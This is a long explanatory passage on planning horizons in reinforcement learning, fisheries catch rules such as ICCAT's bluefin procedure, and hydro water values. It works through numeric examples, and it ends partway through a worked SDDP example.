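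Suppose a controller that acts every hour is typically off by one unit each time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, unrelated errors would add up to about 94 units (the square root of 8,760), while errors all in the same direction would add up to 8,760 units. The developer would see the same one-unit error in both cases, because training measures only the error at each step.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on a simulated combination lock. The software must choose the right action at every position, and any wrong choice sends it back to the start. They compared a method that passed value back one step at a time with one that passed it back 64 steps at a time. The two had similar training errors, but the one-step method's estimates were much further from the true values. When Xu and colleagues lengthened a similar lock from 512 to 4,096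 positions, the one-step method's error grew about a thousandfold. If the individual errors had been unrelated and constant in size, the total would have grown less than threefold, so they must have grown or tended to be in the same direction.

More data and larger models did not solve the problem. Park and colleagues gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour, a thousand times the usual amount, and none solved all four test tasks. A network 35 times larger was not enough either. Passing value back over several steps at once and splitting a task into intermediate goals both helped considerably, but even then no method mastered all four tasks.

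The researchers call these techniques *horizon reduction*. The software can still give distant rewards the same weight, but their value passes through fewer estimates on the way back to the current decision. A reservoir system that decides once a month links this year's release to next year's shortage through 12 estimates, instead of the 8,760 it would need if it decided hourly, but it can't respond to a storm halfway through the month.

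Learning over several steps also has a drawback when the data come from poor decisions. If a fleet overfished, a method that follows its records for several seasons estimates the value of leaving fish in the water from what that fleet did with them next, and so undervalues restraint. Xu and colleagues reduce this bias by following a recorded action only if the software estimates that it is at least as good as the best of several alternatives. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, their method succeeded 74% of the time, against 49% for the best of three simpler methods. It extended only 23% of its updates beyond one step. These robots had goals to reach, so the results apply to fisheries and reservoirs only by analogy.

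### Training runs that stop early

Developers usually train a system in *episodes*, simulated runs that stop after a fixed number of steps and start afresh. A game with a time limit really does end at that point, but in a fishery the stop is just a convenience that lets the software practise from many different starting stock levels. Pardo and colleagues describe the common mistake of treating the stop as a real ending, so that the software counts the last catch and nothing after it.

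Suppose episodes last ten seasons, and the software receives the size of the stock but not which season it is. In about one season in ten, the episode ends and the fish left in the water appear to be worth nothing. The software averages over all ten seasons, so it values next season at about nine tenths of this one. Even if the developer chose not to discount, the system would behave as if the discount rate were 11% and leave about 36,100 tonnes of fish instead of 50,000. If the software also received the season number, it would learn to empty the fishery in the tenth season.

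The remedy is to add the estimated value of the last state whenever time runs out, which Pardo and colleagues call partial-episode bootstrapping. The software learns this end value from experience instead of deriving it from a growth formula. With this change, the one-legged robot learned to hop for at least a million steps after training in episodes of only 200. The method needs reliable estimates, so Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states. A system that has never trained with a nearly empty sea can't reliably estimate the value of one.

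Restarts can also hide the damage from a collapse. Suppose the simulator puts 60,000 tonnes back whenever the fish run out, and the software counts the catches after the restart. Emptying the fishery then brings in 60,000 tonnes every season, six times the sustainable catch. Wan and colleagues found a milder version of this in simulated walking robots that lost ten points for each fall and then started again. Systems that counted the rewards after a restart earned more than systems trained in ordinary episodes by accepting more falls. A higher penalty reduced restarts and sometimes increased the total reward.

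Training without any restarts avoids this problem but is harder. Wan and colleagues tested four well-known algorithms on five robot tasks without restarts. In three of the tasks, none of the algorithms learned to perform reasonably well in most runs. Occasional random restarts generally improved the results, partly because they freed the software from poor states that it had failed to leave by itself, but a real fishery cannot be restarted this way.

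### Wrong growth models

An error in a growth model compounds in a long forecast. Suppose overfishing has left 1,000 tonnes of fish in the example fishery and the manager closes it. A model that puts the maximum growth rate at 0.5 instead of the true 0.4 overestimates the stock by 7% after one year, 39% after five and 63% after eight. If the manager uses this forecast to fix a reopening date and a catch, the date will be too early and the catch too large. Measuring the stock every year and replanning limits the damage.

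Jiang and colleagues argue that when a model is poor, a shorter planning horizon can give better results, even for an owner who cares about the distant future. They separate the discount factor by which the owner judges the outcome, written G here, from the factor γ that the software plans with. If n is the number of observations of each action in each state and R is the largest reward per step, the loss from imperfect planning is, with high probability, at most

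(G − γ)/((1 − G)(1 − γ)) · R + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(L/2n).

The first term is the reward lost by planning over too short a horizon, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches G. The second is the reward lost to errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. L rises with the number of policies that could turn out to be best. When γ is 0, the software takes the largest immediate reward, whatever the model predicts. With a longer horizon, many more policies could be best under some model, so chance errors in the data are more likely to make a bad one look best.

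A test of this used 1,000 randomly generated problems in which the owner's factor was 0.99. With 5 to 50 short records to learn from, the best planning factor averaged no more than about 0.65 and rose with the number of records.

This result should be applied to fisheries with caution. A discount factor of 0.65 a year corresponds to a discount rate of 54%, and at that rate the best plan is to sell the whole stock, however good the growth model is. In the random problems, an action leads to a randomly chosen set of next states, so the effects of one poor choice tend to fade quickly, whereas a fishery can take fourteen years to recover from one. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) notes that a small factor can help when data are scarce, but that the resulting policy can be very poor when judged by long-run results. A developer who lowers the factor because test scores improve may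 not notice that this also makes the system more willing to deplete the stock.

A system can also vary its planning horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that estimates how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is accurate. This made learning more efficient in the paper's experiments. In a fishery, though, data may be scarcest near collapse, which would make the model less accurate there. The method would then use its shortest horizon in the states where recovery takes longest.

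### Missing facts about the stock

Two fish stocks of 50,000 tonnes can grow at very different rates. Suppose one is mostly adults and adds 14,000 tonnes in a year, while the other is mostly young fish and adds 6,000. If both kinds are equally common in the training data, software that receives only the total weight predicts growth of 10,000 tonnes and recommends catching that amount in both cases. The surplus growth in good years then roughly offsets the shortfall in bad ones.

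Software that plans ahead can still run down a fish stock if its growth estimate doesn't account for how fishing changes the mix of fish. Nets that catch mainly large fish leave a younger stock, which regrows less than the software predicts. If the stock grows by 6,000 tonnes a year and the catch is 10,000, the stock loses 4,000 tonnes a year, or 20,000 in five years. A longer planning horizon wouldn't help, because the software would apply the wrong growth figure to every future year.

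*State aliasing* occurs when different situations look identical to the software. Pardo and colleagues studied cases where the software has no information about how much time remains in an episode. In one of their tests, it had three steps to reach a goal on a small grid. Without a clock, it kept heading for goals that were too far away. Their remedy was to add the time remaining to the input. When a missing quantity can't be measured directly, a record of past observations can partly replace it. In a fishery, several years of catches and fish sizes would give some indication of the age of the fish.

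Adding inputs does not always help, and the form of an input matters too. In tests by Wan and colleagues, a swimming robot kept turning, so the angle describing its position drifted to values that were new to the software. Replacing the angle with its equivalent within a single turn did not change the physics, but it made three of the four algorithms perform several times better. Cumulative landings in fisheries are similar because they only rise.

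### Damage that arrives late

A developer who can't measure the health of a fishery may reward the software for landings instead. Landings are a *proxy*, and they rise as soon as fishing increases, while the damage comes later.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which software repeatedly chooses between one point immediately and two points several steps later. If the larger reward comes five steps after the smaller one, the software chooses it only at a discount factor above about 0.87. At a lower factor, it takes the single point every time and earns half as much in the long run.

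The score in this case at least includes the delayed reward, but a test that ends too early leaves it out altogether. In the earlier example, a fixed quota of 10,000 tonnes starts with 40,000 tonnes in the water and fails in the twenty-second season. Over a twenty-season test, the total catch is 200,000 tonnes under the quota and 192,000 under a rule that takes only the yearly growth of 9,600. A developer who compares catches would choose the quota, which looks 4% better, although by then it has cut the stock to about 10,500 tonnes.

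A longer planning horizon can only capture damage that eventually affects the system's objective. If trawling destroys a seabed habitat that supports another fleet's catch, the loss will not appear in the first fleet's landings, however far ahead the system plans. Battery operators face a similar mismatch when they use yearly accounting depreciation to measure wear. To account for damage that the objective misses, developers have to change the objective or add a limit, such as a minimum stock.

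### Objectives without a discount factor

Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that discounting is unsuited to *continuing tasks*, which have no natural end, such as managing warehouse inventory. A policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the software can store a separate action for each state, but large problems require a more compact form, such as a neural network, which can't represent every policy. One policy may then do better when fish are scarce and another when they are plentiful, so the definition no longer identifies a best one.

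Ranking the policies requires a weight for each state. Giving all the weight to the starting state overemphasises the early years of a task that never ends. Naik and colleagues prefer to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The discounted score then equals the policy's average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so the ranking is the same for every discount factor γ. Standard algorithms don't maximise this score because they choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. Changing the discount factor can therefore change their policy, as in the example with one or two points.

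They therefore recommend maximising the *average reward*, the mean reward per step over an unlimited time. In the example fishery, this leads to a stock of 50,000 tonnes and a catch of 10,000 tonnes a year, whether the software decides yearly or hourly. Algorithms for maximising it go back to R-learning, which Anton Schwartz proposed in 1993. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes average reward as particularly useful for tasks that keep returning to the same states, as a well-run fishery does every season.

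Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the average also has a weakness, because it ignores everything that happens in a finite time. A manager who wastes a century before rebuilding the stock gets the same score as one who starts today. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) adds that the average doesn't show which states are better than others. Stocks of 10,000 and 90,000 tonnes both allow 10,000 tonnes a year in the long run, so algorithms must also learn how the states differ.

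*Blackwell optimality* is a stricter standard. A policy meets it if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy also has the highest average reward, and it doesn't needlessly give up reward in the early years. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that one exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed that these problems also have a critical discount factor, and any policy that is optimal for a discount factor above it is Blackwell-optimal.

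The critical factor depends on the choices available. Suppose the owner of the example fishery has only two choices, to hold the stock at 50,000 tonnes or run it down to 25,000. Running it down yields 25,000 tonnes once but reduces the yearly catch by 2,500 tonnes, so holding is better at any discount rate below 10%, or any yearly factor above 0.91. If the alternative is to run the stock down to 49,000 tonnes, the factor must exceed 0.996 for holding to be better. If the owner can choose any stock, there is no critical factor, because the best stock keeps moving towards 50,000 tonnes as the discount rate falls.

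The critical factor is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on how the resource behaves, which the software usually doesn't know in advance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats this objection. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived an upper limit for the critical factor that applies when all the probabilities and rewards are known, but a factor above that limit may be close enough to 1 to make learning slow again.

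None of these objectives makes trial-and-error learning safe where a collapse is permanent. Wan and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy if the software may enter poor states that it can't leave. A system still learning on a real fishery could cause such a collapse before it learns to avoid one.

The argument against discounting is also weaker when the discount rate reflects the owner's own preferences. Grand-Clément and Petrik distinguish discount factors that express a preference for earlier rewards from those that developers add only to make the algorithm work. If the owner does prefer earlier rewards, and discounts at 5%, maximising the average catch of the example fish would give up only about 1.5% of the fishery's value. For the species that grows by at most 4% a year, however, selling the whole stock is worth more than twice as much to that owner as harvesting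 it sustainably. A developer who switches to average reward in that case overrides the owner's preference, even if conserving the species justifies doing so.

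## How do fisheries set catches for the long term, and has machine learning improved on it?

Governments have used the maximum sustainable yield as a fishing target since the mid-twentieth century. In the example fishery, it is 10,000 tonnes a year, with 50,000 tonnes left in the water. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea wrote the target into international law, and the vast majority of regional fisheries bodies have adopted it, according to Tsikliras and Froese.

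Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, trace the policy of maximum sustainable yield (MSY) to a bell-shaped curve that Wilbert Chapman published in a US State Department magazine in 1949 without explaining its shape. The curve divided fisheries into those with too little fishing and those with too much. It put Pacific tuna off Central and South America, which American fleets wanted to catch, in the first group and Alaska salmon, which Japanese fleets wanted, in the second. The curve became the basis for international negotiations, although it had no biological model behind it until Schaefer supplied one in 1954.

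In 1977 the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin published an epitaph for maximum sustained yield, complaining in verse that it set catches too high and did not say how to share them. He also argued that a fleet catching several populations together, at the best rate for the mixture, will overfish the slow-growing ones. His other biological objection was that a manager cannot take the maximum yield of a predator and its prey at the same time, because catching the prey removes the predator's food.

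Pauly and Froese think the epitaph was premature and blame misuse of the concept. Some agencies replaced Schaefer's symmetrical curve with lopsided ones that put the maximum yield at 30 to 40% of the unfished stock instead of 50%, which made depleted stocks look healthier. Managers of orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, treated separate populations on different seamounts as one stock and aimed for 30 to 40% of the unfished total, and many of the spawning groups collapsed.

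The two biologists would keep the maximum yield as a limit that fleets stay below. If a manager aims for exactly the stock that gives the maximum yield, and succeeds, the stock will still be below that level about half the time. Aiming for a somewhat larger stock reduces the catch only slightly. In the example fishery, leaving 60,000 tonnes in the water instead of 50,000 lowers the yearly catch by 4%, to 9,600 tonnes.

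### The collapse of Newfoundland cod

A cautious catch target did not save the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada gained control of most of the fishing ground in 1977 by extending its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles. It then aimed to take about a fifth of the fishable cod each year, less than the maximum yield would have allowed.

But government scientists overestimated the stock in the 1980s, partly because they relied on the catch rates of commercial trawlers. Cod gather in dense groups, so the trawlers could keep finding them while the total number fell. The fleets therefore took a much larger share of the fish than anyone intended. Scientists cut their estimates sharply in 1989, but ministers lowered the quota by less than the scientists advised. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and reopened it commercially only in 2024,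 with a small quota.

The same kind of error would destroy the example fishery. Suppose the rule is to catch one sixth of the fish present when the season opens. With 60,000 tonnes present, the catch is 10,000 tonnes and the stock stays steady. If the manager believes there are twice as many fish as there are, the fleet takes a third instead. It lands 20,000 tonnes in the first season, and the remaining 40,000 tonnes grow by only 9,600. Each season the fleet catches half as much as it leaves in the water, and the fish left behind grow by at most 40%, so the stock shrinks towards zero.

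### Four kinds of harvest control rule

A harvest control rule removes the need to negotiate the catch after a bad survey. Most rules are variations on four types. Under *constant catch*, the fleet takes the same tonnage every year. Under *constant fishing mortality*, it takes the same share of the stock. Under *constant escapement*, it leaves the same tonnage in the water and takes the rest. Under a *sloped rule*, it takes a constant share of a healthy stock, a smaller share of a depleted one, and nothing when the stock is below a minimum.

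The table applies them to the example fishery. Its sloped rule has the same proportions as Canada's default rule, so the share starts to fall when the stock drops below 80% of its 60,000-tonne target and reaches zero at 40%.

| Stock when the season opens (tonnes) | Constant catch | Constant mortality (one sixth) | Constant escapement (50,000) | Sloped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,333 | 0 | 0 |
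| 36,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |

All four rules set the same catch when the stock is on target, and they differ most when it is depleted. Starting from 20,000 tonnes, the constant catch empties the fishery in the third season. Constant escapement closes the fishery for four seasons, and the stock recovers to 60,000 tonnes in time for the sixth. Constant mortality never closes the fishery, but the stock takes seventeen years to reach even 54,000 tonnes. Under the sloped rule, the stock reaches that level in ten years with one closed season.

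Over the first ten seasons, the three rules that respond to the stock produce similar total catches of about 51,000 tonnes under constant mortality, 53,000 under constant escapement and 56,000 under the sloped rule. A fleet with debts may still prefer constant mortality, because it brings in some money every year. But it leaves a stock of only about 44,000 tonnes after the ten seasons, compared with 54,000 under the sloped rule and 60,000 under constant escapement.

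Most US fisheries let fleets take a fixed share of the stock, and often reduce that share when the stock is low, according to *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023). Managers usually set the catch below the highest rate that fleets could sustain indefinitely, for example at 80% of it. Constant escapement, which lets fleets take only the fish above a set stock size, is less common outside salmon fisheries because it requires closures when the stock falls below that size.

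### Testing a rule before adopting it

Unlike the example fishery, a real one has no known growth formula, and a rule that works under one set of assumptions may fail under another. *Management strategy evaluation* deals with this by testing each candidate rule on many simulated fisheries before anyone uses it.

Scientists first build a set of *operating models*, each a plausible version of the fishery. One might have fewer fish than expected, and another might have slower growth. In each simulated year, the computer produces survey results with realistic errors and gives the catch rule only those results, as in a real fishery. The rule sets a catch, the model removes it, and the remaining fish breed. After several simulated decades, the scientists count how often the stock fell too low and how much the fleets landed. Managers choose the rule that meets the probabilities they set beforehand.

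The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose members had often found it hard to agree on catch limits, used this method for bluefin tuna. The procedure that ICCAT (2022) adopted has four aims for the eastern and western stocks:

- at least a 60% chance that the stock is neither overfished nor undergoing overfishing, judged mainly at the end of a 30-year simulation that runs to 2052;
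- at most a 15% chance that it ever falls below 40% of the spawning stock that supports the maximum yield, counting only years 11 to 30;
- the highest catches compatible with those conditions;
- a catch limit that rises by no more than 20%, or falls by no more than 35%, from one three-year period to the next.

Scientists tested each candidate rule on 2,304 simulated histories, running each of 48 operating models 48 times. The risk limit leaves out the first ten years because some models start with a depleted stock that needs time to recover. A rule could therefore pass the test even if it allowed the stock to be dangerously low before 2033.

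The benchmark for a healthy stock also changes over time. ICCAT defines it as a fixed fraction of the spawning stock that would exist without fishing, given how many young fish are currently joining the population. If fewer young fish survive for a reason other than fishing, such as warmer water, the benchmark falls too, and a shrinking stock can still count as healthy. This keeps ICCAT from blaming fishing for such declines, but it does not guarantee any particular amount of tuna.

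### How the bluefin formula works

The formula starts from an index of abundance, J, scaled so that 1 is roughly the average of the 2006–2019 period. For the western stock, J combines a survey of larvae with the catch rates of four fisheries, averaged over three years. Catch rates also misled the cod scientists, although here the simulations add errors of the size and persistence seen in past data. The catch limit before any adjustment is

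limit = c · β · J if J is at least 1, and c · β · J² if J is below 1.

Here c is the western catch in 2020, about 2,269 tonnes, divided by the value of J in 2017. The multiplier β was 0.810 in 2023 and falls by 0.032 a year to 0.586 in 2030, so an unchanged index gives a smaller catch each time. In the eastern formula, the corresponding multiplier rises from 1.235 to about 2.05 by 2027. Squaring J makes this a sloped rule. If the index falls from 1 to 0.5, the limit falls to a quarter of its former level, so the fleet takes half its former share of the fish.

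ICCAT then reduces the change in two steps. It takes the square root of the ratio of the new limit to the old one, then caps the change at a 20% increase or a 35% cut. Suppose the old limit was 2,000 tonnes, the index halves from 1 to 0.5, and β stays the same. The formula gives 500 tonnes, the square root raises this to 1,000, and the cap raises it to 1,300. Because the catch falls by only 35% while the index falls by half, the fleet takes a 30% larger share of the stock. The share doesn't drop below its original level until the next limit, three years later, which is 845 tonnes if the index stays at 0.5.

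Those three years understate the delay, because the newest data in the index are two years old when a limit takes effect. The simulations include these features, so the 60% and 15% figures already allow for them. ICCAT accepted a slower response to a decline in exchange for steadier catches. Its scientists made a similar choice when they tripled the weight of three western data series to avoid a steep drop in typical catches in the 2030s.

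Caps on change can also protect a stock, as they did for bigeye tuna in the Indian Ocean. The formula used there gave a catch limit of 175,005 tonnes, more than twice the existing 80,583, but a 15% cap on increases held the new limit to 92,670. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC, 2026) reports that a separate assessment put the chance that the stock was above its maximum-yield level at 45.6%, so it counts as overfished.

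### When the rule gives an unwelcome answer

The bluefin procedure allows ICCAT to depart from the formula in *exceptional circumstances*, for example if the stock turns out to be in a state that the simulations did not cover. A genetic study raised that possibility in 2025. Scientists compared the DNA of about 9,000 adult tuna with that of about 4,000 larvae and found 56 parent-offspring pairs. The number of matches indicates how many adults there are, because any given adult is less likely to be the parent of a given larva in a larger population. *ICCAT Increases Western Atlantic Bluefin Quota, to Mixed Reviews* (2025) reports that the study estimated about 21,000 tonnes of spawning fish in 2018, which is within the range of the 48 operating models but higher than most of them.

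ICCAT's scientists could not agree whether this was an exceptional circumstance. They gave the commission two catch limits, one from the adopted formula and one from a version retuned to the genetic data, according to a presentation to ICCAT's bluefin panel (2025). ICCAT's decision (2025) acknowledges that, under the rules, the original formula applies when the scientists cannot agree, and that it gives 2,568 tonnes for the western stock.

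The commission instead set the limit at 3,081.6 tonnes, exactly 120% of the formula's figure. Under ICCAT's protocol, a total catch of up to 120% does not by itself count as an exceptional circumstance, so the commission in effect used the entire margin for error when it set the limit. In its press release (2025), ICCAT says the new limit is based on the current management procedure and is an increase of 13%. The formula had called for a cut of about 6%. Critics put the increase at 17% because they also count 100 tonnes that ICCAT moved from the eastern quota to cover accidental catches near the boundary.

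The environmental group WWF complained that political pressure was overriding the science. According to the fishing blog that reports this, the increase is probably too small to do the fish significant harm, and the greater worry is that ignoring the formula will be easier next time. The genetic evidence may well justify a larger catch, but the probabilities that ICCAT adopted in 2022 apply to catches set by the formula, so they don't cover a fleet that regularly takes 20% more.

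Changes to other tuna procedures have also favoured short-term flexibility. A working group for Pacific bluefin recommended an interim procedure but loosened the procedure's cap on catch changes for 2027 and 2028, according to WCPFC, the commission for the western and central Pacific. The conservation group Pew urged members not to make such ad hoc changes again and to accept cuts when the procedure requires them.

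Southern bluefin has had a better outcome so far. Its procedure is designed to give at least an even chance that the stock's reproductive output will exceed 30% of the unfished level by 2035. CCSBT, the commission that manages the species, now estimates output at 28%, up from 23% in the 2023 assessment, and expects it to reach the target by 2028. One stock is too little evidence to tell how much of the improvement is due to the rule, but the fishery has stayed open while the stock rebuilds.

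### What happens when software learns the rule?

Management strategy evaluation can only choose among rules that somebody has already thought of. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* gives this as a reason to try reinforcement learning, which can search rules of almost any shape. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues had trained a fishery agent that matched a known optimum for a single species, but it was still unclear whether learning could do better where nobody knows the best rule.

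Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested this on a simulated ecosystem with three species. X and Y compete with each other, and a predator, Z, eats both. Each year, the manager sees the exact size of every population and decides what share of X and Y to catch. A simulation lasts 200 years but ends early if any population crashes below 0.05. Without fishing, each would range between about 0.5 and 1. The reward is the total catch, minus a penalty of 100/t for a crash in year t. The penalty is 10 points for a crash in year 10 and 1 point for a crash in year 100, though either crash also forfeits all later catches.

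They compared the learned rule with the best constant-escapement and constant-mortality rules, which they found by trying thousands of combinations. The results depended on how complicated the fishery was.

| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species | The software learned constant escapement; constant mortality did considerably worse |
| Three species, fleets catch X only | All the rules did about equally well |
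| Three species, fleets catch X and Y | The learned rule did best, then constant mortality |
| The same, with X's growth rate falling by half over a century | The learned rule kept its lead |

The simple rules failed in the last two fisheries mainly because the predator, Z, which nobody was fishing, ran out of food. Constant escapement lets the fleet take all of X and Y above fixed levels, however few predators are left. The learned rule resembles constant escapement, except that the amounts of X and Y it leaves depend on the other species. When Z declined, the learned rule cut the catch of both prey species so that Z could recover. Constant mortality could also prevent most crashes, but only with lower fishing rates that reduced the catch by about 15%.

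The learned rule received the sizes of all three populations, while each simple rule responded only to the species it governed. Part of the learned rule's lead may therefore come from the extra information rather than from learning. A manager could write a formula that leaves more of X and Y in the water when Z is scarce, but the study did not test one.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues randomly changed the numbers in their model to check whether their result depended on them. The learned rule still did better than constant escapement when the changes were fairly large. However, they trained a new rule for each altered ecosystem and tested it on that same ecosystem. Managers face a harder problem because both the model used to train the rule and the survey data they apply it to are inaccurate. The researchers leave both problems to future work.

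The one-species test also revealed a weakness. The software correctly closed the fishery over a range of stock levels just below the target, but it fished heavily at some very low levels. The researchers suspect that it learned this early in training, when a crash was often imminent and catching the last fish earned more than leaving them. Once it had learned to avoid crashes, it rarely encountered such low stocks again and had little chance to correct the behavior. A manager who adopted the rule would discover the problem only after a collapse had begun, unless someone had checked the rule's output at very low stock levels.

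### When does it help to weigh the fish?

Felipe Montealegre-Mora, Carl Boettiger and two other fisheries scientists then modeled a single species with a more realistic life cycle, the walleye of Alberta's lakes. Anglers there enter a lottery for permits to keep fish. In most years similar numbers of young walleye join the population, but each simulated year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number. The model follows 20 age classes for 1,000 years, long enough for about 25 of these events. The simulated manager sees only survey results, with a typical error of 10%.

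Many different rules produced nearly the same yield. The study's other question was whether the manager should also measure the average weight of the fish, which helps tell a young stock from an older one of the same total weight.

The answer depended on the objective. One version of the manager maximised the total catch. A second raised each year's catch to the power 0.6 before summing, so doubling one year's catch raised that year's score by only 52%, which favoured steady catches. A third counted only fish more than ten years old, as trophy anglers might. The table shows average scores over 500 simulations. Scores are comparable only within a column.

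| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default sloped rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Sloped rule, tuned by computer | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned rule, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned rule, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, a sloped rule with three tuned numbers did as well as a neural network with thousands. The sloped rule's score differed from that of Canada's default rule by about 10%, which is about as much as one rule's score varies between simulations because of chance differences in when big generations appear. For steady catches, taking the same share of the fish every year did practically as well as any other rule. Using the average weight of the fish did not help, because the rule that used it reacted to survey errors and changed the catch too often.

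For trophy fish, measuring the average weight raised the score by about 30%. After a huge generation appears, the average weight drops, and the learned rule closes or nearly closes the fishery. About 8 to 15 years later, when those fish have grown large, it opens the fishery and may take around three quarters of the catchable fish in a year. Without the average weight, the software couldn't time this well and scored slightly lower than a rule that catches a constant share of the fish.

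In that last comparison, the tuned sloped rule scored 89 and the constant share scored 96. But a sloped rule becomes a constant share if its thresholds are set low enough, so the best sloped rule can't do worse than the best constant share. The search, which tried 70 settings, must have missed better ones. When a learned rule beats a tuned rule, some of its lead may therefore come from poor tuning of the other rule.

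Anglers might also reject the winning trophy rule. It allows little or no fishing for years, and at high stock levels it lowers the fishing rate as the stock grows, which the researchers call highly non-intuitive. The objective gives no weight to an open season, so the software was not optimizing for one.

Both studies are simulations, and neither reports a fishery that sets its quota with a learned rule. Alberta's managers set walleye limits from indicators measured in autumn netting surveys. A body such as ICCAT would also find a neural network harder to negotiate over than a formula that every delegation can check by hand. To avoid this problem, scientists could study what the network has learned and express it as a simple rule, such as "catch less prey when predators are scarce". They could then test that rule in a management strategy evaluation, using operating models that the network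 was not trained on.

### Software that finds fish, sets seasons or counts the catch

Artificial intelligence can affect a fish stock without setting the yearly quota. A Russian tool directs fleets to places where they are likely to find fish, which increases throughput (the catch per day at sea). Such a tool mainly saves fuel and time if inspectors enforce a quota on the total catch, but it increases the total catch if the government limits only the number of days at sea.

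A fish-finding tool can also distort the data behind a quota. If it helps boats catch 20% more per day, and the scientists who estimate the stock from catch rates do not know this, they will conclude that there are 20% more fish. Under a formula like ICCAT's, if the index is above 1 and based entirely on such rates, the next limit would be about 10% too high, even after the formula's square root reduces the change.

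In the Gulf of Mexico, a model sets the length of the fishing season for gag grouper, a reef fish popular with anglers, so that the catch matches an existing limit. If the limit is 200 tonnes and anglers land 5 tonnes a day, the season should last 40 days. The model doesn't have to account for the next decade, because whoever set the limit has already decided how much to leave for later. The main difficulty is predicting how anglers will behave. If a shorter season makes them go out more often and they land 6 tonnes a day, they will exceed the limit by 20%.

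European camera monitoring is meant to improve estimates of fish stocks. Crews sometimes throw unwanted fish overboard, and if nobody records those deaths, scientists underestimate how many fish the fleet kills. The European Union will require cameras on some larger boats from 2028, and software can help inspectors identify, count and measure the fish in the footage. Length measurements also show whether the catch consists of many young fish or a few old ones, the same information that helped with trophy walleye. Whether better data change the catch limit depends on the rule that sets it. ICCAT, for example, has set a constant limit of 30,844 tonnes a year for western Atlantic skipjack from 2026 to 2028, so new measurements will not affect that limit until the next review.

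## How do energy operators choose between using water and batteries now or later?

Stored water does not breed, so an operator who holds back a unit of it has one unit later and no more. Holding it pays only if electricity will be worth more then. Suppose a dam holds enough water to generate one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity, which sells for €60 today. Next season it will sell for €30 if the rains are good, which has a probability of 0.7, or for €200 if they fail. On average, the stored water will bring in

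0.7 · €30 + 0.3 · €200 = €81,

so the operator should keep it. This €81 is the *water value*, the expected worth of keeping one more unit of water in the reservoir.

Holding the water doesn't require much patience, since selling today is better only if the operator values money next season at less than 74% of money today. But a one-week plan that gives no value to water left at the end of the week will release it. Holding the water will also look like a mistake most of the time, because in seven seasons out of ten the operator ends up selling it for half of today's price.

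The water value falls as the reservoir fills. If the reservoir is nearly full, good rains will spill the extra unit, so it will earn money only if the rains fail. Its value is then 0.3 · €200, or €60, and the operator gains nothing by waiting.

A national operator that runs a whole power system usually tries to minimise costs. For such an operator, the water value is the amount by which one more unit of stored water lowers the expected cost of supplying electricity later (Brigatto, Street and Dias Garcia, 2026, *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts*). The operator can then treat water as a fuel with that price. If the water value is €81 per MWh, it runs every gas plant that generates for less than that before it releases any water.

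### Stochastic dual dynamic programming

In principle, an operator can calculate water values by working backwards, a method called dynamic programming. It finds the cheapest decision in the last month for every reservoir level and inflow, then does the same for the month before, adding the average cost of the month that follows. Pourahmadi and Boomsma (2022), in *Approximate dynamic programming for profit estimation of connected hydro reservoirs*, explain why this becomes impractical with many reservoirs. If each of 160 reservoirs has ten possible levels, there are 10^160 combinations to check. The number of inflow sequences also grows quickly, with 30 possibilities a month giving 24.3 million sequences in five months.

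*Stochastic dual dynamic programming* (SDDP), which Mario Pereira and Leontina Pinto published in 1991, skips most of these cases. It simulates the system forward to find reservoir levels that are likely to occur, then works backwards and estimates future costs only around those levels.

In a simple example, a small power system must deliver 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in each of two seasons. Its dam starts with enough water to generate 80 GWh. No rain falls in the first season, and in the second the rivers add either 20 or 80 GWh, with equal probability. Gas plants supply up to 60 GWh a season at €50 per megawatt-hour, and diesel generators cover the rest at €200. Water left after the second season has no value.

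1. The computer has no estimate of the second season's cost yet, so it starts from zero. The cheapest first season then uses all 80 GWh of water and 20 GWh of gas power.
2. Next, the computer solves the second season from an empty dam. The cost is €7 million if the rivers bring 20 GWh and €1 million if they bring 80, or €4 million on average. One more MWh of stored water would replace diesel power in the dry case and gas power in the wet one, saving €125 on average. These two numbers define a straight line, on which the future cost is €4 million minus €125 for every MWh left in the dam.
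3. The computer plans the first season again using this line. The line reaches zero at 32 GWh, so the new plan leaves 32 GWh in the dam. From there, the second season costs €1.2 million on average, and another MWh would save only €25, because it would replace gas power in the dry case and nothing in the wet one. This gives a second line.
4. The two lines cross at 20 GWh, and at every reservoir level the higher one is the better estimate. Below 20 GWh, water is worth €125 per MWh, which is more than gas power costs, and above it only €25. The plan therefore leaves 20 GWh, and the estimated future cost now equals the true one.

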